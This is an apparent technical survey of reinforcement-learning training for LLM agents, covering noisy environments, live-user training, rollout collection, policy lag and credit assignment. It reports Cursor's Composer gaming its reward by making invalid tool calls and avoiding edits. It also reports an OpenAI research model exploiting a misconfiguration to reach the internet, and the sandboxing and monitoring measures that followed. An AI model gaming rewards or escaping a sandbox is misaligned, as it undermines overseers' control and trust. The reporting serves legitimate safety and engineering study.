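Search results on the real web can vary in two ways. At step *k* of training, action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* and observation *o* with probability $P_k(s', o \mid s, a)$. The environment is *random* if the same state and action can have several outcomes, and *non-stationary* if the probabilities depend on *k*.

A tool that times out on 5% of calls throughout training is random but stationary. An online shop that moves its checkout button one day is non-stationary, though it may involve no randomness, since the old click always worked before the move and always fails after it.

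| Source | Randomness | Non-stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Time-outs, truncated or wrong output | A new version with other arguments or a higher failure rate |
| Search engines | Different results for identical queries | The index gains and loses pages |
| Websites | Slow pages, layouts that vary between visits | A redesign |
| Simulated users | Replies sampled from a model | The trainer replaces or retrains the simulator |
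| Real users | Different people, wordings and moods | People adapt to the agent, or a new group starts using it |
| Other agents | Actions sampled from their policies | They are learning too |

More data reduces the error caused by randomness, but if the environment has changed, adding old data can make an estimate worse. Suppose one search tool finds the right page 80% of the time until an update reduces this to 40%, while a second tool stays at 65%. A trainer who pools 900 rollouts from before the update with 100 from after it will estimate the first tool's success rate at 76%, with little sampling error, and wrongly favor it over the second.

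The policy's own progress doesn't make an environment non-stationary. A better agent gets further into a website and reaches new pages, but the site still responds to each click in the same way. If a seller on the site is also a learning agent, however, the same offer may succeed one week and fail the next because the seller has learned to bargain. Sun and colleagues avoid this by freezing their simulator's weights, but they deliberately change the odds through the noise schedule. The reward can then stay level while the policy improves, because the task is getting harder.

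Including the date in the hidden state, as with the server's clock earlier, would make any environment formally stationary, but the trainer still couldn't collect more rollouts from last month's web.

### How small failure rates compound

Even when the odds are fixed, long episodes magnify them. If an episode needs *n* tool calls, each fails independently with probability *p*, and the agent cannot retry, a sequence of correct actions succeeds with probability

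$$(1-p)^n$$

The middle column below applies this to an episode that needs 20 calls. In the last column, the agent may repeat each failed call once, so a step fails only if both attempts fail.

| Failure rate per call | Success without retries | Success with one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 36% | 95% |
| 10% | 12% | 82% |

With one retry, a tool that fails 10% of the time is about as reliable as one that fails 1% of the time. Retrying is therefore among the most valuable habits an agent can learn in an unreliable environment, but an agent cannot learn it in an environment where nothing fails.

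The last column is optimistic because real failures tend to cluster, so a second call during an outage will probably fail too. Retries also use up turns. At a 10% failure rate, the agent needs about 22 calls on average, so an interaction budget of 20 would cut off most of the episodes that could have recovered. Some actions are also unsafe to repeat. If a bank transfer times out, the money may already have moved, so the agent should check the balance before it tries again.

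### When luck looks like skill

GRPO scores each rollout relative to others for the same task, which works best when the rollouts differ only in what the agent did. Suppose a group has eight rollouts of a 20-call task. In four, the agent does everything right, and in the other four it makes a fatal mistake. If the tools always work, each good rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each bad one gets −1.

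If each call now fails 10% of the time, without retries, all four good rollouts also fail in about 60% of such groups. Every reward is then 0, and the group provides no learning signal. In another 33%, exactly one good rollout succeeds. It receives an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven receive −0.38 each. Three of those seven contain the same correct actions as the successful rollout, but the update penalizes them as much as the four with the fatal mistake. At a failure rate of 1%, only about one group in a thousand would have no successful rollout.

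This kind of luck doesn't push training in the wrong direction on average. Correct actions still succeed 12% of the time and fatal mistakes never do, so the difference emerges over enough groups. But this takes many more rollouts, each of which is long and uses a lot of compute.

A high failure rate can also change which policy is best, and more rollouts will not correct this. Suppose a shortcut needs 5 calls instead of 20 but gives the right result only half the time, and one failed call ruins either method. If 10% of calls fail, the shortcut succeeds 30% of the time and the thorough method 12%. If 1% fail, the rates are 48% and 82%. The failure rate is therefore part of an environment's realism, because an agent trained with unusually unreliable tools will correctly learn to take shortcuts and may keep taking them after deployment with more reliable tools.

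Resetting helps with the sampling problem. If all eight rollouts start from the same state, differences in their scores cannot come from the starting conditions. A sandbox could also give every rollout in a group the same failures at the same calls, although this keeps the rollouts comparable only until the agent makes different calls. On a live site, two rollouts that start ten minutes apart may face different conditions. Sun and colleagues found that rewards rose more smoothly with their simulator than with the real search engine, which they attribute to control over document quality.

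### Training with injected noise

A trainer can also add failures to a sandbox on purpose. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added noise to synthetic customer-service and shopping environments. Their noisy users leave out details, change their minds or add irrelevant information, but the underlying task stays the same so that it remains solvable. Their noisy tools return an error, a truncated reply, wrong information or needless detail. A 72-billion-parameter model produced the noise and played the user.

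Each task gets 64 rollouts. Training begins without noise, and later up to half of the rollouts include it. The trainer keeps comparing the success rates of clean and noisy rollouts on the same tasks. When the gap for one type of noise falls below 5 percentage points, the trainer makes that noise more severe and applies it to more rollouts.

Chen and colleagues also compute advantages separately for the clean and noisy rollouts, which removes part of the luck described above. Suppose 60% of the clean rollouts succeed and 30% of the noisy ones. If all 64 rollouts, half of them noisy, shared a single average, every success would receive +1.11 and every failure −0.90. With separate averages, a success receives +1.53 under noise and +0.82 without it, while a failure receives −0.65 under noise and −1.22 without it. Luck still affects comparisons among the noisy rollouts, because each has its own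 random failures.

They tested the models in six domains, such as airline bookings and food delivery, with and without noise. The table gives the average success rate across the six domains, weighted equally. "Ordinary training" is GSPO, a variant of GRPO that their method builds on.

| Model | Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
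| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With injected noise | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | With injected noise | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Training with noise raised scores by about 4 to 5 points when the agent was tested with noise and by 1 to 2 points when it was tested without it. The gains without noise are small, but they appear in all six domains for both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise makes training harder and helps the agent learn to recover from errors.

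Applying noise to every rollout removed nearly all the benefit of training on delivery tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on only 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 21.5% for the full method, 16.0% for training without noise and 11.8% for the untrained model. On clean delivery tasks, it also did barely better than the untrained model. The amount of noise may not be the only cause, because a run without clean rollouts also has no gap between clean and noisy success rates to guide the schedule. Dropping only the gradual schedule lowered the success rate on noisy tasks by 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error of a test this size.

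Training with noise also changed the agent's behavior. On retail tasks, noise nearly doubled the number of tool calls the untrained 8-billion-parameter model made per episode, from 7.1 to 13.9. Ordinary training left the number under noise almost unchanged at 13.7, and training with noise reduced it to 11.4. The agent trained with noise also wrote about twice as much text to the user, whether or not noise was present.

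The test resembles the training, which is one reason for caution. Several of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark, and it divides noise into user noise and tool noise, as the training does. The gains show that agents can learn to handle familiar kinds of failure, but they are weaker evidence that agents can handle failures nobody anticipated.

They also barely cover changing interfaces. A call that times out may well work the next time, but if a redesign renames an argument, the old call fails every time, and the agent has to notice this and read the documentation again. Chen and colleagues list noise that evolves over time among their topics for later work.

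Abdelaziz and colleagues come somewhat closer to this problem by varying the tools. They add three to eight unrelated tools in 40% of their generated conversations, and remove the lists of permitted values from the tool descriptions in 30%. In some tasks they hide a tool that the agent needs, so that it has to ask or decline. These changes should favor an agent that reads the descriptions each time over one that has memorized a fixed set of tools. Reading the descriptions each time would probably also help after a redesign. But the changes happen between tasks, and the agent never has to discover that a tool it used successfully earlier now works differently.

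### Training on live users

The user may be the hardest part of the environment to imitate. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that these environments must resemble a real user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect a fake one. A policy that can distinguish the two could learn habits that appear in only one of them.

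Cursor therefore also trains on real use, as *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes. The editor records how people respond to the current version of the model. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day. The short cycle also limits how far the data lag behind the policy. The signal is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

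For Composer 1.5, Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, although a product with this much traffic can measure small differences well. Simultaneous comparison is the right design for a non-stationary environment. If Cursor had compared this week's users with last week's, the effect of a new programming framework or a public holiday could have been mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

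An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests edits as the user types. According to Cursor, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer. Tab is much closer to a contextual bandit than Composer is, because the user accepts or ignores each suggestion almost at once.

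When a model trains on live users, the system that collects the data becomes part of the environment. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, had made an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples and the second by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a reward is harder to exploit with real users than on a benchmark. That depends on whether the reward captures what users want, which it didn't in either of these cases.

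Most users currently respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because the user would judge a finished piece of work. The longer delay would also give the codebase and the users' habits more time to change between an action and its reward.

### Why OpenAI took frontier training off the internet

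Cursor's experiments mostly risked frustrating its users and damaging their code. A model that is good at breaking into computers can do more damage while exploring, and in 2026 this led OpenAI to interrupt the model's training twice.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused the training mainly because its models had been involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and because early tests suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the pause ended.

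OpenAI then required stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model. It designed the network so that a break-in at one point would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. When the monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so a sandbox for a highly capable model is no longer cheap.

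These measures didn't prevent another incident. In September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report on KSL. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 with additional safeguards. It now bars internet access during frontier training.

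OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) makes sandboxing the main safeguard for the research stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order.

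The rule prevents OpenAI from training its frontier models in the style of DeepResearcher. OpenAI can use sandboxes, stored replies and simulators, but it would have to build in any time-outs, redesigns or difficult users it wants its agents to encounter. A company could still learn from records of deployed use, as Cursor does, without connecting the training job to the internet.

Sealing an environment is also an engineering problem, and OpenAI had not fully solved it when it resumed training. On October 22, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. KSL also reported that by then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents.

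## Collecting long episodes and keeping training stable

Training repeats a loop in which the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the trainer scores them and updates the weights, and the machines that generate rollouts load the new weights. When an episode includes test runs, web pages and dozens of model calls, generating the rollouts can take most of the time, and some take far longer than others. Developers can wait for the slow ones, which leaves hardware idle, or continue without them and train on data from older weights.

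### Waiting for the slowest episode

In *synchronous* collection, every rollout in the batch must finish before the update starts. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some tasks the longest 1% of rollouts are at least ten times as long as the median. A batch of 128 rollouts has a 72% chance of containing at least one of these, and most of the processors then sit idle until it finishes. Adding processors helps little, because each step of an episode depends on the one before. *Seer* (2025) reports that the slowest rollouts can account for nearly half of the collection time.

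Even a synchronous system can avoid some of this waste by having the processor generate one agent's next turn while another agent waits for its environment. In *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025), this reduced training time from 10.2 to 8.3 hours on software tasks, and from 13.4 to 8.4 hours on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

*Asynchronous* collection runs generation and training at the same time. AgentRL, by Zhang and colleagues, puts them on separate groups of processors. After each update, the trainer takes whatever episodes have finished, so the batch size varies within limits. To keep old episodes from piling up, AgentRL caps the queue and empties it at every step.

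Many asynchronous systems still send new weights to all the generating machines at once. A machine in the middle of a long episode then either holds up the others or switches weights partway through. In Laminar, each machine loads the latest weights when it finishes its batch. When several machines have only a few slow episodes left, Laminar also moves those episodes onto fewer machines. This frees the rest, and it raised generation speed by 26% in one test. Each episode still comes from a single version of the weights, which was never more than four versions behind the trainer's.

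On mathematics problems, Laminar ran on up to 1,024 processors and handled an average of 2.6 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous system, with a maximum of 5.5 times as many. When the model could also make up to eight calls to a code sandbox, Laminar was on average 2.6 times as fast as the compared systems.

Faster processing doesn't guarantee faster learning. On the mathematics task, Laminar's reward improved about 1.8 times as fast as the synchronous system's for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter one. The synchronous system was the next best because the other asynchronous systems lost more from stale or mixed data than they gained in speed. This helps explain why, as *Seer* notes, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training.

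### Short episodes arrive first

Suppose half of all tasks take five minutes and half take an hour, and the trainer starts 100 episodes and updates on the first 50 to finish. The first batch will contain only short tasks. If the system keeps starting random new tasks and never discards an episode, the mix eventually evens out, but by then the policy has had many updates on short tasks alone.

The skew is permanent if the system discards slow episodes. *StaleFlow* (2026) describes a technique that starts more rollouts than necessary and cancels the unfinished ones once the batch is full. *Libra* (2026) found that failed episodes were concentrated among those with many tool calls, so cancelling the slowest rollouts removes a disproportionate share of failures. The batch then overstates the policy's performance, and tasks that can only be solved slowly may drop out of training.

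One remedy is to collect a stock of episodes before the first update. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting this stock into bins by length and drawing one episode from each bin for every batch. The training system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) can discard some of the short episodes that arrive early, and it limits how many tasks from each dataset run at once.

*VenusRL* (2026) deliberately runs short episodes first. It argues that only a finite number of them can overtake a long episode, because a limit on the age of the data also limits how far generation can run ahead of training. The argument holds only if the system waits for a long episode that reaches the age limit instead of dropping it.

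### Policy lag and the importance ratio

*Policy lag*, or staleness, is the number of updates between the weights that produced an episode and the weights now in training. The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own episodes, so old episodes give a biased estimate. The textbook correction multiplies each episode's contribution by its *importance ratio*. With μ for the old policy and θ for the current weights, this is

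$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t}\prod_{k} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid h_t, y_{t,<k})}{\mu(y_{t,k} \mid h_t, y_{t,<k})}$$

An episode counts double if the current policy would produce it twice as often as the old policy. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio if the environment hasn't changed since the episode was collected.

The correction is exact on average but useless for long episodes. Suppose the ratio has a geometric mean of 0.999 per token. Over 10,000 tokens this multiplies to

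$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

The ratios must average 1 across all episodes the old policy could produce, so a few rare episodes have enormous ratios. The estimate depends mostly on whether the batch includes one of them. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, it takes nearly 500 million old episodes to match the precision of one fresh episode.

PPO's usual clipping avoids this by treating every token separately. A ratio of 0.999 is far inside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the update goes ahead almost as if the data were fresh. The estimate is stable but biased, because it corrects the probability of each token given the history but ignores how likely that history is under the current policy. If the old policy opened the wrong file in turn two and the current one no longer does, the remaining turns train the agent for a situation it will rarely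 meet. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) identifies both the mismatch in token probabilities and the mismatch in histories.

Clipping by turn accounts for more of the change, but small changes in token probabilities compound, as in the earlier example of a 200-token turn with a ratio of 1.49. If that turn has a positive advantage, clipping removes its whole gradient, including the part from tokens whose probabilities barely moved. If the advantage is negative, the penalty remains and is multiplied by 1.49. These problems are most likely in long turns. Neither method corrects for changes in earlier turns.

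Limiting the lag itself is therefore safer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a cap on the share of old data and a mask for tokens that are too stale. Reusing data creates lag even without asynchronous collection. In the RAGEN experiments described next, agents that got fresh rollouts for every update learned faster and generalized better than agents that reused each set for five or ten updates.

### The echo trap

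In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four tasks: a choice between two gambles (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a walk across slippery ice (Frozen Lake) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). Each batch had 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting situations, and episodes lasted up to five turns. The WebShop agents, which started from a larger model, improved steadily, but the Bandit and Sokoban agents improved at first and then collapsed.

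Early in training, the Bandit agents reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later they repeated the same phrases and made the same choices. Wang and colleagues call this the *echo trap*. The agent trains on its own output, so a phrase that happens to accompany reward becomes more frequent, which makes it even more frequent in the next batch.

The table gives the training steps at which warning signs appeared in the spread of rewards among rollouts of the same task and in the size of the gradient.

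| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near 10 | Collapses near 10 | 110 |

The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps' warning on two tasks and none on Sokoban. A drop in the spread is also ambiguous, because the spread shrinks when an agent masters a task too. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.22 at 95%. The gradient spikes are easier to interpret but come too late, since the runs rarely recovered after them.

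The main remedy is to train only on the starting situations with the widest spread of rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% postponed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it throughout the run. GRPO benefited less. Wang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely actions could gain probability faster. The experiments mostly used 0.5-billion-parameter models trained for at most 200 steps, so the step counts won't carry over to larger projects.

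The trap can also take a form that is harder to see. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning still varies in wording but no longer depends on the task. Such an agent might have a dozen ways to write "I should move the box towards the target" and use them for every puzzle. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, misses this. With *X* for the input and *Z* for the reasoning,

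$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Trainers usually monitor the last term, the variety of reasoning for a given input. This variety can stay high while the mutual information *I*, which measures how strongly the reasoning depends on the input, falls to zero.

To estimate the mutual information, the trainer computes how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch. If the prompt that actually produced the reasoning gives it the highest likelihood no more often than chance, the reasoning has become a template that doesn't depend on the prompt. Across training runs, a measure of this kind had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with success, while entropy measures had correlations with the wrong sign, from −0.11 to −0.14.

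*RAGEN-2* traces the problem to tasks where all rollouts score about the same. Their advantages are close to zero, so most of the update comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which push in the same way whatever the task. Filtering out these tasks raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. With GRPO, filtering lowered the Frozen Lake result by 3 points. Filtering also stopped helping when the ice was extremely slippery, because differences in reward were then mostly due to luck.

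*EvoTrainer* (2026) diagnosed an echo trap in a software-engineering agent whose long episodes had degenerated. One attempted fix multiplied the reward by an efficiency factor. The number of turns fell at first, as intended, but then episodes collapsed to about one turn and almost every group of rollouts stopped providing a learning signal. A version without the multiplier trained for hundreds of steps without collapsing this way.

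### Comparing algorithms

In the original RAGEN runs, PPO stayed stable longer than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where random slips make returns hard for a critic to predict. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared more algorithms on their TextWorld quests. RLOO uses the average reward of the *other* rollouts for the same task as its baseline and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Reinforce++ also has no critic and normalizes advantages over the whole batch. The table shows success rates.

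| Quest and model size | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | Reinforce++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 1.5 billion | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| 8 steps, 1.5 billion | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 steps, 7 billion | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% | 72% |
| 8 steps, 7 billion | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% | 33% |

PPO won every comparison, and by more on the longer quests. RLOO beat GRPO in three of the four rows and both failed in the other, although the paper's closing advice ranks both GRPO and PPO above RLOO. The 88% may come from the earlier run with a 16-step budget, which would overstate PPO's lead, but PPO would still be far ahead without it. GRPO can still work on agent tasks, since Wang and Ammanabrolu used it to train software agents that improved a lot.

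### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning

Wang and Ammanabrolu also asked how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations, which the model imitates first, and reinforcement-learning episodes. They assumed that one demonstration uses as much of the budget as ten episodes. All training used four-step quests.

| Demonstrations | Episodes | Success on 4-step quests | Success on 8-step quests |
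|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

The paper recommends 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, and concludes that reinforcement learning is essential for generalization. Its table supports the use of demonstrations better than it supports the claim about reinforcement learning. A few dozen demonstrations help a lot, since even 5,000 episodes without any reached only 88% on the easier quests and 12% on the harder ones. But demonstrations alone came within 4 points of the recommended mix on the harder quests and beat it by 10 on the easier ones. The results are also erratic. Before any reinforcement learning, models trained on 60, 80 and 100 demonstrations solved 53%, 29% and 55% of the harder quests, so a difference of 4 points means little.

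The demonstrations have to come from the same environment as the reinforcement learning. When Wang and Ammanabrolu started TextWorld training from a model that had imitated ALFWorld episodes, or the reverse, the policy quickly collapsed.

### Learning from one rollout per task

GRPO and RLOO need several rollouts of each task, so a finished episode has to wait for the slowest rollout of the same task. A critic removes that need but usually requires memory for a second model. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy as its own critic. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the agent never writes, and trains the difference between the model's scores for them to predict the return. The trainer reads this prediction before each turn, uses it to compute one advantage per turn, and applies that advantage to every token in the turn. PPO's ratio and clipping are still applied to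 each token separately.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAPO succeeded on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 95.8% for PPO with a separate critic and 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop the rates were 83.6%, 82.3% and 66.1%. SAPO needed 15% to 36% less peak memory than PPO, and about 23% less time per update on ALFWorld. Since PPO did about as well, the large lead over GRPO probably comes from having a critic and turn-level advantages, and the single rollout mainly saves resources. Sharing one set of weights requires care, since success on ALFWorld fell to 85.7% without rescaling the targets for the predictions.

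*FlashREINFORCE* also uses single rollouts but has no critic. It subtracts an average reward across different tasks, so each episode is available for training as soon as it ends. This baseline is cruder, because a failure on a nearly impossible task is penalized as much as a failure on an easy one.

### Signs that a run is failing

*FlashREINFORCE* warns that developers cannot tell a working recipe from a failing one after only a short run. They therefore have to track several measurements throughout training, because the average reward may be among the last to change.

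| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within groups become nearly equal while the average is high | The agent has mastered these tasks | Whether it still learns on harder ones |
| Rewards within groups become nearly equal while the average is flat or falling | Echo trap, or tasks that are too hard | Whether rollouts repeat the same phrases and actions |
| Gradient spikes | Late-stage collapse, very stale data or unmasked observations | The rollouts and masks in that batch; an earlier checkpoint may be the only way back |
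| Varied reasoning that fits any task equally well | Template collapse | Whether the model can match reasoning to its prompt |
| Ratios far from 1 before the first update on a batch | Policy lag, or probabilities computed from the wrong context | The age of the data and the saved contexts |
| Episodes in the batch are much shorter than those still running | Fast episodes are crowding out slow ones | The lengths and outcomes of cancelled episodes |
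| The number of turns falls towards one | The reward favors brevity over success | Success rate by episode length, without the efficiency bonus |

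## Assigning credit to turns from the final outcome

When an agent works on a software task for an hour and the hidden tests then fail, the trainer has only a single reward of 0 to update every turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts agents' episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. If the agent failed because of one wrong tool call in turn three, dozens of the other turns may have been good. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each decision contributed to the result.

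The simplest method is *trajectory-level credit*, which gives every action in an episode the same advantage. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formulates the usual multi-turn version of GRPO this way. Trainers can also gather more information by rewarding single turns or replaying parts of an episode, but several methods assign finer credit using only the final score.

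### Why one shared advantage works on average

Suppose that the only reward is a final score $R$ and nothing is discounted. The return still to come is then $R$ at every turn. Write $Q(h_t, a_t)$ for the average final score after history $h_t$ and action $a_t$, $V(h_t)$ for the average before the agent chooses its action, and $\mu$ for the average over all episodes of the task. In *RTPO*, Li and colleagues split the trajectory-level advantage into three parts:

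$$R - \mu = \underbrace{R - Q(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{later events}} + \underbrace{Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)}_{\text{this turn's advantage}} + \underbrace{V(h_t) - \mu}_{\text{earlier events}}$$

The trainer only wants the middle part. The part for later events averages zero once the history and action are fixed, by the definition of $Q$. The part for earlier events is the same whichever action the agent now takes, so it cancels out of the gradient like any baseline. This leaves

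$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

where $A$ is the turn's own advantage. Trajectory-level credit therefore follows the right gradient on average, even though it makes no attempt to tell turns apart. (Whether it makes the method a bandit method is a separate question.)

Li and colleagues warn that the shared advantage can have the opposite sign to a turn's true advantage, which reverses the update. These reversals are common in single rollouts but average out over many. They also derive a bias from comparing actions taken in different states. This bias makes individual advantages wrong, but it shifts the advantages of all actions available in the same state equally, so it also cancels out of the gradient, leaving noise as the main problem with trajectory-level credit.

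### How routine turns add noise

Many turns have little effect on the result. For example, a coding agent can check test failures by running the whole test suite, running one failing test or reading a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug stays about the same. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls such turns *routine* and turns whose actions affect the return *critical*. The share of critical turns is the *decision density*, ρ.

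When the agent runs the whole suite, trajectory-level credit makes that choice more likely if the agent later succeeds and less likely if it fails. These updates cancel on average but not in any one rollout. Unless the updates from different routine turns are strongly correlated, their variances add, so the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of routine turns while the useful signal stays the same.

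Suppose that 4 turns out of 100 are critical and every turn adds about the same variance. With trajectory-level credit, the total variance is then 25 times that of the 4 critical turns alone, so the trainer needs about 25 times as many rollouts for an equally precise gradient. A perfect critic would remove the noise from the 96 routine turns by giving them zero advantage. Pernot and Retault show that the resulting improvement in signal-to-noise ratio over trajectory-level credit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are critical. Here, $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ is 5. Long episodes are therefore less of a problem for trajectory-level credit when most of their turns are critical.

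In an artificial test environment, the agent has to choose the right door at a few points, with an adjustable number of routine turns in between. When one turn in 51 was critical, the signal-to-noise ratio was 17 times as high with a perfect critic as with trajectory-level credit. When every turn was critical, the ratio was still 2.3 times as high with the perfect critic.

The effect on training was much smaller. With one critical turn in 51, trajectory-level credit needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as credit from a critic to reach an average reward of 0.9. When every turn was critical, both needed about the same number. The critic's values here came from extra rollouts, which the step count doesn't include, and the policy was a small transformer, not a language-model agent. The gap is probably smaller for real agents, because few of their turns are perfectly routine and a policy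 that nearly always makes the same routine choice adds little noise.

### Biases from GRPO's normalizations

More rollouts reduce noise, but GRPO divides by quantities that depend on the rollouts, which can bias the update no matter how many the trainer collects.

One of these is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share *p* of the rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when 4 of 8 rollouts succeed and 0.33 when only 1 does. Dividing by it therefore makes the same difference between success and failure count 1.5 times as much in the second group. With rewards of 0 and 1, this changes how much each task counts, but not the average direction of its update. With graded rewards, it can change the direction too.

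Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, called this a difficulty bias and tested their own algorithm with and without the division. Without the division, the success rate on WebShop rose from 65.0% to 67.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.8% to 75.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On ALFWorld, it fell by 0.6 percentage points for both. The gains on WebShop were about as large as the variation between training runs, so the bias may matter little in these tasks.

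GRPO also averages over lengths. In the objective from *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, the gradient before clipping and the KL penalty is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{1}{L_{i,t}} \sum_{k=1}^{L_{i,t}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t,k} \mid h_{i,t},\, y_{i,t,<k})$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $T_i$ the number of turns in rollout *i* and $L_{i,t}$ the number of tokens in turn *t*. If one rollout fails after 10 turns and another after 40, each turn of the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. Each token of a 1,000-token turn gets a tenth of the push that a token of a 100-token turn gets. Since the policy influences both lengths, the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected score. An agent that fails slowly gets a weaker penalty per turn than one that fails fast. Dividing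 by fixed numbers instead would avoid this.

### Four rollouts, three kinds of credit

Suppose an agent has two turns to fix a bug. It opens a file in the first turn and edits it in the second. Four rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. In rollouts 1 to 3, the agent opens the right file and reaches the same state. It then makes the right edit in rollouts 1 and 2 and a wrong one in rollout 3. In rollout 4, it opens the wrong file, where no edit can fix the bug. The table shows the advantages, not divided by the standard deviation.

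| Rollouts | Action | Trajectory-level credit | Grouping by shared state | Accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Open the right file | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/6 |
| 1 and 2 | Make the right edit | +1/2 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 3 | Open the right file | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/6 |
| 3 | Make a wrong edit | −1/2 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | Open the wrong file | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 4 | Edit the wrong file | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

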